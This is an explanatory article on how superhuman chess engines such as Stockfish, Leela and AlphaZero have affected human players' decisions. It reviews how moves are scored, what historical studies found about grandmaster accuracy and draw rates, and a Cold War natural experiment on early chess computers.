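# How Superhuman Chess Engines Change the Choices People Make

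## Chess engines and how a human move is judged against them

A chess engine is a computer program that evaluates chess positions and recommends moves. The two best known, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, are free to download. Engines have been stronger than every human player since the mid-2000s, and Stockfish's developers now say this is true of their program even on old or low-end hardware. People have kept playing chess, and in 2019 alone they played more than a billion games online, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020).

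Chess sites and tournament databases record these games move by move, the online ones often with the time each player took, and an engine can score every move afterward. Other kinds of work in which machines have overtaken people seldom have a full record of what people chose, and even more rarely an agreed way to judge each choice. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have therefore turned to chess to study how people make decisions when a stronger machine is available. They ask whether players copy the machine, hand decisions over to it, or get better at deciding for themselves. Their findings depend heavily on how they score moves, and they usually do so with an engine, the same kind of machine whose influence they are trying to measure.

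### Search and evaluation

A chess engine has two parts, a search and an evaluation. The search plays out possible moves, the replies to each move, and the answers to each reply. The evaluation gives a score to the positions where the search stops. By convention, scores are in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and a positive score favours White. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for it, a rule computer scientists call minimax. If a move by White leads to +1.5 after a weak reply and −0.5 after the best one, the move is worth −0.5.

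The tree of continuations grows too fast for a complete search. White has 20 legal moves at the start, and both sides usually have more later. Even a program that examines millions of positions a second would get only perhaps eight or ten half-moves (single moves by one player) deep if it searched every move, according to the Stockfish FAQ. Engines therefore discard most branches early and look further down the few that seem important, such as checks. At a nominal depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. As a result, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a slower, exhaustive search would find. An engine's evaluation is therefore an estimate, and a longer search can change both the score and the recommended move.

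### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, had an evaluation with more than 8,000 features, including king safety, trapped pieces and passed pawns. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. Three of the machine's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that the team spent most of the time between the two matches on the evaluation because they thought the search was already good enough. The machine used 480 special-purpose chips and averaged 126 million positions a second on its longer searches during the 1997 match.

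1997 is too early a date for studying human decisions, though, because nobody could buy Deep Blue or practise against it, and the company sent it to the Smithsonian afterwards, according to IBM's short corporate history, *Deep Blue*. Programs for home computers caught up with the best humans a few years later. In October 2002 the commercial program Deep Fritz drew an eight-game match 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion. In 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with a version of Fritz that ran on four Intel processors. Desktop programs then won decisively in 2005 and again in 2006, the second time against Kramnik, and nobody has staged a major match of the kind since. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) traced the ratings of publicly available programs from 1985 onwards and likewise found that they climbed steeply to the level of the top humans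 by the early to mid-2000s, then jumped past it.

The next change was that an engine learned its own way of evaluating positions. On 5 December 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program with no handwritten chess knowledge beyond the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its neural network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. The program started from random play and played against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, and its estimates towards the actual results. In 100 games against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 engine championship, played at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28, drew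 72 and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. A year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a longer test with three hours a side plus 15 seconds a move, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. Strong players who studied the games noticed how readily it gave up material for advantages that took a long time to appear.

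DeepMind kept AlphaZero private. It released ten games at first and another 200 a year later, according to Bilalić and colleagues, so players could study AlphaZero's moves but couldn't use it to analyze their own positions. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer effort to reproduce AlphaZero as open-source software, changed that in 2018. Lystad's *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero* introduced it to users of the chess site Lichess shortly before a match against a grandmaster (the highest title in chess). Grandmasters now use Leela widely to prepare for games, according to Google Arts & Culture's *How AI is Shaping the Chess World*.

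Stockfish followed on 6 August 2020, when its developers added a neural network small and fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. They had trained it on engine evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* lists test games in which the learned evaluation made the engine more than 80 rating points stronger than the handwritten one did. The current release, Stockfish 19 from 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than its predecessor. Its developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions rescored with a Leela network, so the two engines that players consult most are no longer independent of each other.

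### Four forms of exposure

Exposure means any contact with a stronger system, and in chess a player can have that contact in four quite different ways.

One way to use a chess engine is to play against it. At full strength it almost always wins, which is neither fun nor instructive, so chess sites offer weakened versions, usually by limiting how far ahead they search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether this makes an engine play like a weaker person. They used 15 versions of Stockfish with different limits to predict the moves of human players at various ratings. Stronger versions predicted better at almost every level, so the best predictor of a mediocre player's moves was an engine that plays far better chess. Weakened engines evidently make different mistakes from people, so someone who practises against one may be learning to punish mistakes that people seldom make. The researchers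 trained an alternative, Maia, on human games. Each of its nine versions predicted best for players rated near those whose games it was trained on.

More often, players probably use the engine after the game. The player loads the moves, and the engine marks the errors and shows what it would have played. This AI feedback has a well-known weakness. It shows the better move and the size of the loss but not the chess idea behind the move, so the player has to work out the idea or do without it. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) starts from this gap.

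Competitive players prepare their openings (the first phase of a game, much of it played from memory) at home with an engine, often with a particular opponent in mind. Veselin Topalov used an IBM Blue Gene/P supercomputer to prepare for the 2010 world title match. Players no longer have the engine once the game starts, but they may still be repeating its moves an hour later.

Consulting an engine during a game is cheating in normal competition, and tournaments now scan players for electronic devices. This live advice is legal in advanced chess, a format Kasparov introduced, and researchers can also provide it in experiments. The advice can be a specific move to play (an action signal) or only a warning that the decision is critical, which leaves the player to find the move (an attention signal).

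### Imitation, deference and learning

Any of these contacts can improve a player's moves, through imitation, deference or learning. A player imitates the engine by reproducing its choices without needing the reasons for them, and defers to it by letting its recommendation replace their own judgement when choosing a move. Learning here means making better decisions without the engine's help, including in situations the engine never showed.

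Memorisation, cheating and better understanding can all lead a player to the same move. Suppose a player who used to castle early in a certain position now pushes a pawn, which is the engine's choice. They may have memorised the move the night before, checked a phone in the bathroom during the game, or understood that the pawn move stops the opponent's only source of play. A score for that single move can't distinguish between these explanations, so the evidence has to come from what happens when conditions change.

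A player who imitates an engine should match it closely in familiar openings and drop back to their old standard once the opponent leaves the memorised lines. A sharper test is to alter the position slightly so that the engine's recommended move no longer works. A player who knows the move but not the reason for it will tend to play it anyway. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that many methods for training machines from demonstrations need the learner to be in the same state as the demonstrator or a similar one, which nobody can guarantee in chess outside the early game. People who copy an engine's moves face the same limit.

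People can defer to an engine only when it is present, so deference can be tested by comparing the same people's choices with and without its advice. A better test records a player's own choice first, then shows the engine's recommendation and checks whether the player switches. Cases where the advice is wrong are the most informative, because a player who abandons a good move for a bad recommendation cannot simply have been persuaded by the recommendation's quality. If deference is the only effect, the quality of players' moves should return to its earlier level as soon as the advice stops.

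To count as learning, a player's improvement has to last after they stop using the engine and extend to positions it never showed them. Both conditions are necessary, because a player can remember a memorised opening for months, and can do well in new positions while an engine is supplying the moves. People who play a lot of chess also improve without an engine, so the comparison must include similar players who were not exposed to one. Such players are hard to find, because those who choose to review their games with an engine are likely to be keener than those who don't, and might have improved faster anyway. Researchers avoid this self-selection problem by assigning exposure at random, or by finding an outside event, such as the release of a program, that gave it to some players and not others.

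A player can begin by imitating and understand later. The tests examine what a given improvement consists of when it is measured, without assuming that any player only imitates or only understands.

### Ratings and the gap between players and engines

Improvement over a career usually appears in a player's Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses, by more when the result is a surprise. Most amateurs lie between 1000 and 2000, and rarely do more than five people in the world stand above 2800. The gap between two ratings works as a forecast. If the stronger player is d points ahead, their expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

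E = 1/(1+10^(-d/400))

The Elo formula gives a player an expected score of 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating, and about 0.91 against one rated 400 points lower. Bilalić and colleagues list Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, at 2851 and Stockfish 16 at more than 3550. A gap of 700 points gives the engine an expected score of about 0.98. They put its chance of winning at 99.9 percent and conclude that Carlsen would need about 1,000 games to have a chance of winning one. That doesn't follow from the formula, because an expected score of 0.999 requires a gap of 1,200 points. An expected score also differs from a chance of winning, since a draw counts as half a point. An engine that drew four games in every hundred and won the rest would score 0.98 without losing any.

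Their figure may still be closer to the truth than the formula's, because the 700 is uncertain. An Elo rating is meaningful only within a group of opponents who play one another, and engines and grandmasters play hardly any serious games against each other. Stockfish's developers point out that to place it on the human scale, a person would have to play it long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins. Engine ratings also vary with the playing conditions. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3553 in short games and 3665 in very long ones.

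Draws also shrink the rating gaps between the strongest engines. AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 in 2017, which the formula converts to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The following year it scored 574.5 out of 1,000, a lead of only about 50 Elo points, even though it lost fewer than one game in a hundred.

### Scoring a single move

Ratings summarise the results of games, each of which contains dozens of decisions. To score one decision, a researcher has an engine evaluate the position, then compares the player's move with the engine's preferred move.

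The crudest measure is the best-move match, the share of a player's moves that are identical to the engine's first choice. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) records whether each move matches, counting any of several equally good moves as a match. It also measures how much worse the player's position became than it would have been after the engine's move. In one example, a move left Black 0.19 of a pawn worse off. This difference is called the centipawn loss when it is given in hundredths of a pawn, so the loss here is 19.

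A best-move match treats a harmless second choice and a lost queen as the same failure. The match rate also depends on an engine setting. *Value and Points Expectation* (2025), a set of University at Buffalo lecture notes, puts agreement about 2 to 3 percent higher when the engine looks only for its best move than when it ranks several. Stronger players also match engines more often, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found for every version of Stockfish they tried, so a high match rate alone is not evidence of copying.

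Centipawn loss has the opposite trouble, in that the same number can mean very different things. Two pawns' worth of error in a level position may decide the game. When one side is already a rook and a bishop ahead it hardly matters. The usual remedy is to convert centipawns into winning chances first. Lichess publishes its conversion, which it derived from games between players rated 2300:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2/(1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

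This is an S-shaped curve, steep around zero and flat at both ends. Draws count as half, so "expected score" would be a better name for the result. The win-probability loss of a move is the drop in Win% that it causes, and Lichess turns that drop into an accuracy score for the move:

Accuracy% = 103.1668 × e^(−0.04354 × drop in Win%) − 3.1669

A 200-centipawn error comes out as follows from three starting points.

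| Evaluation before and after | Win% before | Win% after | Win-probability loss | Accuracy of the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to −200 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 17.6 | 45 |
| +400 to +200 | 81.3 | 67.6 | 13.7 | 54 |
| +800 to +600 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 4.9 | 80 |

The error lowers the winning chance by about 18 percentage points from an even position and about 5 from a winning one, although the centipawn loss is the same in all three rows.

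The accuracy score for a whole game, also from 0 to 100, is more artificial. Lichess divides the game into short stretches, gives more weight to moves from stretches where the evaluation varied more, and averages the result with a harmonic mean, which a few bad moves pull down sharply. Its developers say they tuned the calculation to match what players feel the number should be. Long, quiet endings raise the score. Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* removes everything from move 33 onwards in a drawn game between Blübaum and Sindarov from the 2026 Candidates tournament. White's accuracy falls from 95.5 to 92.8 and Black's from 94.3 to 90.6.

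Every conversion of this kind also depends on whose results it uses. Grandmasters in slow games turn a lead of a pawn and a half into a win far more often than club players in fast ones, so the curve should be steeper for them. The Buffalo notes fit such a curve to more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000, but leave open the question "whose win expectation will you use?" Stockfish's developers use the program's own win expectation for its scale, and now define an advantage of 1.00 as a 50 percent chance of winning when it plays a copy of itself.

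### The trouble with an engine as yardstick

All four measures judge a move by its closeness to the engine's assessment, which is not quite the truth because chess remains unsolved. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) describes the basic case, in which the engine ranks one move above another even though both lead to the same result with best play. It is hard to call the lower-ranked move an error. This objection has little force for gross mistakes. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) accepts the engine as precise enough to catch a language model's blunders, while conceding that the score measures agreement with a computed optimum. The objection matters more when the differences are small. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a test of machine-written chess commentary,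 drops 60 of its 325 positions because the move in question lost between 10 and 20 points of winning chance, a range in which human annotators often disagree with the engine for sound practical reasons. Elite players rarely make mistakes as large as hanging a queen, so much of the difference between them lies in that range or below it.

A more serious difficulty in studying engines' influence is that memorising an engine's moves improves a player's score just as better understanding does. Suppose a player who loses an average of 30 centipawns a move in 40-move games memorises the engine's first 15 moves in all their openings. Their average loss falls to about 19, a large improvement by the standards of this literature, even though the moves they find themselves are no better than before. Researchers therefore discard the opening, but they disagree about where it ends. Bilalić and colleagues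 drop the first ten moves of each game, while McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg drop the first ten half-moves, which is only five moves a side. Other researchers have dropped the first 15 moves. No cut-off fully removes the effect of memorisation, because preparation in some openings runs deeper and because a player who reaches move 16 from a well-prepared opening may have an easier position to handle.

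Engine scores do not correct for how easy a position is to play. *Ailed* (2026) compares moves by players rated around 1100 with those of an engine built to play under simulated stress. Both lose more centipawns when they are behind, where good moves are harder to find. In hopeless positions the loss shrinks again because there is little left to lose. A player can therefore lower their average loss by steering for simple positions or by playing on in lost ones.

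An engine evaluates a move as if the opponent were as strong as the engine. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, Barthelemy (2025) computes the entropy of the engine's main line, which is low when each move is more or less forced and high when there are several plausible alternatives at every step. Most players below expert level handle high-entropy lines badly, especially when the evaluation is within a pawn of equality, as it is in about two thirds of positions. Two moves with the same evaluation may therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for a human opponent to answer.

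A player will sometimes choose a move that the engine rates slightly lower because it gives the opponent more trouble. On the Lichess curve, a move that takes a level position to −30 centipawns lowers the player's winning chance by 2.8 percentage points. If the opponent then makes a 200-centipawn mistake, the player stands at +170 and the winning chance rises by about 18 points. The move therefore helps on average if it draws such a mistake in more than about 15 games out of 100, assuming that the engine's own choice would have drawn none. Anderson and colleagues call this speculative play and leave it out of their definition of error. Top players do it deliberately, and they now prepare such moves to surprise opponents who have studied with the same engines.

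Players can be judged by their results as well as their moves. In *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, Ismail (2023) builds a score that rises with the points a player wins and falls with the size of their mistakes, as judged by an engine. Over more than a million moves by 20 leading grandmasters, Bobby Fischer and Magnus Carlsen both score 157, on a scale where 100 is an average player, even though Fischer's mistakes add up to 0.75 of a point per game and Carlsen's to 0.66. Ismail attributes this to Fischer's moves provoking more errors. That may be right, but the scores for these grandmasters aren't adjusted for the strength of their opponents, and weaker opponents would produce the same pattern. Results are also limited as evidence about engines because one player's win is another's loss. If everyone learned equally from engines, the average score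 would stay at one half and ratings might not change.

For a small part of chess, tablebases provide a better standard than any engine. They store the outcomes of every position with up to six pieces, which programmers have solved by working backwards from the final positions. Anderson and colleagues used them to study blunders, counting a move as one only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. After excluding positions where no blunder was possible, they had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on one online server and 880,000 by top players. This method doesn't depend on an engine's evaluations, but it doesn't address copying, since players can memorise endgames too. It also doesn't cover the crowded positions in which most games are decided.

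Scoring moves with a second engine is easier but helps less than it seems to. Someone who trained with Stockfish may have picked up its biases as well as better judgment, and scoring their moves with Leela could in principle separate the two. But Stockfish's network is now trained on scores from a Leela network, so the engines presumably share some biases.

Researchers can separate learning from the alternatives by giving players problems to solve without the engine, before and after the exposure, and comparing them with a group that solves the same problems without the exposure. An engine may still mark the answers, because the test is whether players find good moves alone. The problems must also be new. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* applies this standard to explanations by requiring that the ideas that account for a move also tell favourable positions from unfavourable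 ones in continuations that weren't used to produce those ideas. Newness is harder to ensure with people. Almost any middlegame position is literally new, but a player who has memorised one sacrifice on a particular square will find it again in many positions that no engine ever showed them, including some where it loses.

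## Elite players' moves from 1985 to 2021

Historical studies have to use grandmasters' tournament moves, because nobody tested these players on unfamiliar positions both before and after engines overtook them. In tournaments, players recall some moves from memory and work out others at the board. Bilalić and colleagues studied tournament moves from 1985, when engines were too weak to interest a grandmaster, to 2021, when Stockfish used a neural network.

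For each year, the researchers selected the 20 highest-rated players in the world, the 20 highest-rated under 20 (juniors) and the 20 highest-rated over 65 (seniors). They collected these players' games at normal time limits, excluding rapid and blitz, from a commercial database of almost ten million games. Stockfish 16, searching to depth 15, then scored moves 11 to 60 of each game, producing more than 11.6 million scored decisions, half by the selected players and half by their opponents. The researchers had registered in advance their hypothesis that top players and juniors would gain more from advances in AI than seniors.

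They also measured how good the engines were, using the best program of each year on the Swedish Computer Chess Association's rating list and leaving out the private Deep Blue and AlphaZero. The best available program reached 2712 in 2002, about Kasparov's rating in 1985. By 2006 it had reached 2872, a rating that only Carlsen, among the humans in the study, later equalled.

### How much the players improved, and when

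The top players' accuracy each year had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of that year's best engine. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. In the last five rows of the table below, a negative number means that players lost less, or erred less often, as engines got stronger.

| Correlation with the best engine's rating | Top 20 | Juniors | Seniors |
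| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Best-move match | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Centipawn loss | −0.71 | −0.49 | −0.62 |
| Win-probability loss | −0.47 | −0.65 | −0.57 |
| Inaccuracies (50 to 100 centipawns) | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| Mistakes (100 to 200 centipawns) | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.38 |
| Blunders (200 centipawns or more) | −0.29 | −0.14 | −0.45 |

The very best players show the strongest link of any group in accuracy but the weakest in win-probability loss, though the paper describes the link as strongest among them. In formal comparisons between groups, the only statistically significant difference was between top players and seniors in best-move match.

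In the top players' column, the smaller the error, the more closely its frequency tracked engine strength. Part of this pattern may be noise, because elite players blunder so rarely that the yearly averages vary widely. But if the improvement really was mostly in small errors, it came in the range where an engine's evaluation is easiest to dispute, and where a player who has only adopted the engine's style of play will appear to have improved.

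Because a correlation doesn't show when the improvement happened, the second analysis fitted a smooth curve to each group's data without assuming a straight line. The top players' curve is level until the mid to late 1990s, rises until the early 2010s, flattens, and falls at the very end. The juniors were already improving before the late 1990s, then improved much faster, and they too declined at the end of the period. The seniors' curve shows no clear trend until the mid-2010s and then rises.

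In the third analysis, the researchers looked for sudden breaks by fitting eleven models, with zero, one or two breaks, and testing how well each predicted data points they had held back. The model that predicted best has a level stretch, then a jump, then a slope, and the date of the jump can differ between groups. For the juniors the jump falls around 1999, with nearly all the estimates between 1998 and 2000. For the seniors it falls in the mid-2010s. The top players have no significant change point in accuracy. Their best-move match has one around 1986, but that is the second year of the data, so it means that the series rose more or less throughout.

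This last result is hard to reconcile with the smooth curve, which puts nearly all of the top players' improvement into about fifteen years. When the researchers fitted break models to the top players alone, they could find a break in the mid-2000s, when engines overtook the best humans, but models with a downturn in the late 2010s fit about as well. The top players did improve, but the data aren't enough to determine exactly when.

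The evidence for the junior jump is stronger. The same breaks appeared when models fitted to players' games with white were used to predict those players' games with black, which makes a statistical fluke less likely. This test can't identify the cause, because whatever changed for juniors around 1999 affected their play with both colours.

The senior result is the weakest. Many of the top seniors played little or not at all in some years, and the early figures are based on an average of only a couple of hundred decisions, compared with almost a thousand by the mid-2010s. The researchers concede that the jump may only reflect better data. In the last few years of the series, the seniors also score significantly better than the juniors and no worse than the world's top 20, which is another reason for doubt, because any senior who played at that level would have been in the top 20. It seems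 more likely that the seniors were playing easier positions or weaker opponents, and the accuracy measure doesn't correct for either.

### Two series that rise together

Almost any two things that grew between 1985 and 2021 will correlate strongly. Engine ratings, for example, would also correlate with the number of mobile phones in the world. Ordinary significance tests offer little protection, because they treat the 37 years as independent observations even though each year closely resembles the one before.

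A stricter test would be whether players improved more in the years after engines had improved more. The curves suggest that the top players didn't. Engines improved quickly from 1985 to the mid-2000s, but the best players' accuracy stayed level for roughly the first decade of that period. Bilalić and colleagues reply that elite players could learn little from engines until the engines were nearly as strong as they were, which is reasonable. If so, the relationship should have a threshold, and a single correlation over the whole period doesn't test for one.

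Chess players were also getting better long before they had engines. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, scored the moves in more than 24,000 professional games against an engine's choices. World champions and their opponents played these games between 1890 and 2014, according to *Better than our predecessors* (2020), a news release from LMU Munich, Sunde's university. Nautilus' *Scientists analyzed 24000 chess matches to understand cognition* quotes the researchers as writing that performance "increased steadily over the course of the twentieth century". Computers can't explain the improvement for most of that century, so some of the rise after 1985 may continue that earlier trend.

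The rise steepened in the 1990s, when engines on home computers became widely available, according to the science news site Scimex. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain. Bilalić and colleagues calculate that between 1995 and 2010 the share of best moves rose by over 8 percent in the world-champion data but by only about 2 percent among their own top 20. They suspect that the difference comes from the narrower world-champion sample. Its make-up depends on who held the title and whom they played, so it can change considerably in fifteen years.

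Strittmatter and colleagues find that players' performance rises sharply until their early twenties, peaks at about 35 and then declines, and that this pattern has shifted towards younger ages over time. They tie the shift to cohort effects (people born later do better at a given age) and not to period effects (everyone active in a given year does better). A tool that helped all professionals as soon as it went on sale should produce a period effect, while one that mainly helps those who grow up with it should produce a cohort effect, which fits the juniors' jump around 1999. However, no method can separate the effects of age, period and cohort without a further assumption, because a player's age is the calendar year minus the year of birth.

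Even a clean cohort effect could have several explanations other than engines. One is the internet, which arrived at the same time. Before it, young players learned from books, coaches and whoever was nearby, so those in countries with little chess history were at a disadvantage. By the late 1990s, anyone with a connection could download databases of master games and find strong opponents. Bilalić and colleagues define their first "AI revolution" as powerful home computers together with the internet, so by their own definition the 1999 jump is not evidence about engines alone.

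A larger talent pool could also explain improvement in the top players' moves. The top 20 is a different group each year, and if more children take up chess seriously, the best 20 will be stronger even if nobody learns anything from an engine.

### Younger grandmasters

People often cite the falling age of new grandmasters as evidence of computers' influence. Bobby Fischer earned the title in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, a record that stood until Judit Polgar beat it by two months in 1991. Sergei Karjakin lowered it to 12 years and 7 months in 2002, and Abhimanyu Mishra later lowered it to 12 years and 4 months.

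The record fell by almost three years in the eleven years to 2002 and by three months in the two decades after that. Most of the fall came before home engines were stronger than the best humans. Weaker engines can still help children improve, and the slowdown may only mean that the record was already close to the youngest age possible. Still, the dates fit the spread of databases and the internet at least as well as they fit the arrival of superhuman engines.

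A record is also the achievement of one unusual child, so it can fall because more children are trying or more tournaments offer a chance to qualify, even if the typical young player hasn't improved. People have also disagreed about why young players were doing so well. Howard argued in 1999 that the cause was rising human intelligence. *Rise of intelligence*, a reply, found greater access to chess knowledge and better training techniques a more likely explanation.

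### The first ten moves

Bilalić and colleagues start at move 11, which keeps much memorised engine analysis out of the scores. It also excludes the phase in which engine preparation matters most, so we can learn little from the study about what may be elite players' main use of engines. A player who gained a great deal from preparing at home could show no gain in these data.

Preparation also runs past move 10, probably further now than in 1985, so some of the rise since the 1990s could come from longer memorised lines rather than better judgment. Analysing the moves by stage of the game would help distinguish the two. If memorisation explains the gain, it should be concentrated in moves 11 to 20 and mostly gone by move 30, whereas a gain from better judgment should appear at every stage. The published analysis pools moves 11 to 60, but the data and code are online, so this reanalysis may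 be possible.

### Neural-network engines

The second change the study tested was the arrival of engines that had learned to evaluate positions for themselves. In Go, professionals' moves improved sharply within two years of the release of such a program. Bilalić and colleagues found no similar improvement in elite chess. Only the seniors improved, and they began improving before the new engines came out.

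The researchers' main explanation is that the older engines were already far better than any human, so players had little more to learn from a somewhat stronger one. They estimate that neural networks added less than 30 Elo points. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of more than 80 in their own tests, but both figures are small compared with the engines' lead of several hundred points over humans. It may also take players years to turn new ideas into better moves.

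The decline among top players and juniors in 2020 and 2021 is harder to explain. It is visible in the yearly averages, although the change-point analysis doesn't identify it as a break. Bilalić and colleagues remark that it came exactly when Leela became available, but elsewhere in the paper they correctly date Leela to 2018. They suggest two other causes: faster time controls, which had become common even in serious tournaments and left less time for hard decisions, and the pandemic, which had players competing from home. The second is plausible, but the study they cite for it is about face masks.

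The pandemic also changed which games took place. For *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) assembled records of 3.9 million classical games between players rated 1500 or higher. Their totals average about 48,000 games a month in the five years before March 2020 and about 13,000 a month in the year and a half after. If elite events shrank similarly, the last two points in Bilalić and colleagues' series are based on fewer games and an unusual selection of them.

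That leaves very little evidence on the new engines. Stockfish gained its neural network in August 2020, so the study covers less than a year and a half of free access to it, nearly all during the pandemic. The study could easily have missed an effect of ordinary size.

*Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalić and Vaci, 2024), a conference abstract from the same research group, reached the opposite conclusion. Based on 2.8 million decisions, it reported substantial gains at both milestones, the late 1990s and the late 2010s, and said that adult elite players were the ones who benefited considerably from neural networks. The full paper analyzed four times as many decisions and did not find that result. Its introduction still states that the best players "markedly improved" at both points, which the paper's own results and abstract contradict. A correction in April 2025 replaced two of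 the figures but left that sentence unchanged.

### Carlsen after AlphaZero

Of all elite players, Magnus Carlsen is the most likely to show the influence of the new engines in his moves. In June 2019 he called AlphaZero his hero and said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". Commentators also noticed the change. From 2018 he often gave up material for active pieces and long-term pressure, which most players avoid because the outcome is so uncertain. Between July 2018 and October 2020 he played 125 elite games without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83. That is a score of 67 percent, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 120 points over his average opponent.

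Bilalić and colleagues plotted his accuracy for every year since 2006. It peaked around 2012 and 2013, well before AlphaZero existed. His accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but below that peak, and in 2020 and 2021 it was clearly worse.

Carlsen may have changed his style without changing the quality of his decisions. Alternatively, accuracy may be the wrong measure, because it doesn't count the extra mistakes his sacrifices may draw from opponents. His rating gives this second explanation some support, since it reached 2872 in 2019, as it had in 2013, when his moves were more accurate. The researchers also scored his opponents' moves, so they could check whether opponents made more mistakes against him after 2018, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

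The case relies on one player's account of himself during the best run of results in his career, but it shows that an engine can influence what a champion wants to play without visibly affecting the usual scores.

### More draws after 2021

Ben-Moshe and Genesove carry the story to November 2023, for a much broader population and with game results in place of moves. They start from the problem that ratings can stay put when everyone improves together. After each game a player's rating changes from R to

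R′ = R + K × (S − E)

where S is the actual score, E the expected score and K a constant that sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a player rated 1800 and another rated 1600 both become 100 points stronger. The expected score for the first is still 0.76, they score about as before against each other, and neither rating moves.

Stronger players draw more often, so a general improvement should raise the share of draws at any given rating. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found such a rise. About 24 percent of games ended in draws from 2015 to early 2020, with no upward trend, compared with about 28 percent after September 2021. The median rating fell from 1951 to 1928, which should by itself have slightly reduced draws. A change in who played doesn't explain the increase either, because draws also rose by about four percentage points among pairs who met both before and after the pandemic with the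 same colours.

After the pandemic, players rated 2000 drew as often as players rated 2144 had before it, and players rated 1700 drew as often as players rated 1906 had. Ben-Moshe and Genesove point to Stockfish 12, released in September 2020 with a neural network, as the likely cause.

The timing is only suggestive, because the release fell in the middle of the pandemic, when few people were playing in tournaments and a great many were presumably playing and studying online. A year of extra practice could have much the same effect as a better engine. Draws also don't distinguish learning from imitation, since two players who have memorised the same safe line will draw without either understanding more than before. Ben-Moshe and Genesove did not observe moves, openings or engine use.

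Their estimates are compatible with the flat results for elite players. The apparent gain shrinks as ratings rise, from 206 points at 1700 to 144 at 2000. A straight line through those two values reaches zero at about 2700, roughly where the world's elite begins. That is a long extrapolation, since three quarters of the post-pandemic ratings in their data are below about 2150.

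## When strong programs reached some players before others

All elite players gained access to strong engines at about the same time, so there is no group without engines to compare them with. But two outside events, the Cold War in chess and South Korean conscription in the board game Go, separated players who had a program from players who didn't.

### Chess computers and the Iron Curtain

In 1977 Fidelity Electronics began selling the Chess Challenger, a chessboard with a built-in processor that could play against its owner. Worldwide sales of such machines were about 300,000 in 1979 and 1.4 million in 1981. Soviet players had to do without them because their own industry made no competitive model and a Western embargo kept out foreign electronics. Imports grew only around 1989, as the Iron Curtain fell.

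Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used this gap of twelve years to estimate what the machines did for people's chess. They followed about 20,000 tournament players from Western Europe and the Soviet Union between 1970 and 2000, through more than 500,000 games, and fitted this model:

rating = player's own level + β × access + effect of age + effect of the year

Access is 1 for Western players from 1977 and for Soviet players from 1989, and 0 before those years. The other terms account for differences between individual players, the usual rise and fall over a career, and anything that changed for everyone in the same year. The coefficient β measures how much more one region's players improved while only they had the machines. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences.

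In the working-paper version, Gaessler and Piezunka estimate β at about 11 Elo points, which raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 0.50 to about 0.516. The two regions followed similar trends before 1977, diverged in the 1980s and converged again after 1989. A general Western advantage, such as greater wealth, probably would not produce this pattern. But Soviet players also gained more freedom to enter foreign tournaments in 1989, which could explain some of the convergence.

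The 11-point estimate may well be too low. Western players mostly played one another, so their ratings would have missed much of any shared improvement. Games between the two regions avoid this problem, and in those games access to chess computers raised a player's chance of winning by 6 percentage points. Between equal players, that corresponds to a lead of roughly 20 to 40 Elo points, depending on whether the extra wins replaced draws or losses. Centipawn loss, which depends less on the opposition, fell by 0.36 on average, but the standard error was 0.30, so the true change could be zero.

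When the early machines played White, they always opened the same way, so their owners usually took White themselves. If practice on the machine caused the improvement, players should have improved more in games with White. Their centipawn loss fell by 0.71 in White games and 0.38 in Black games, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

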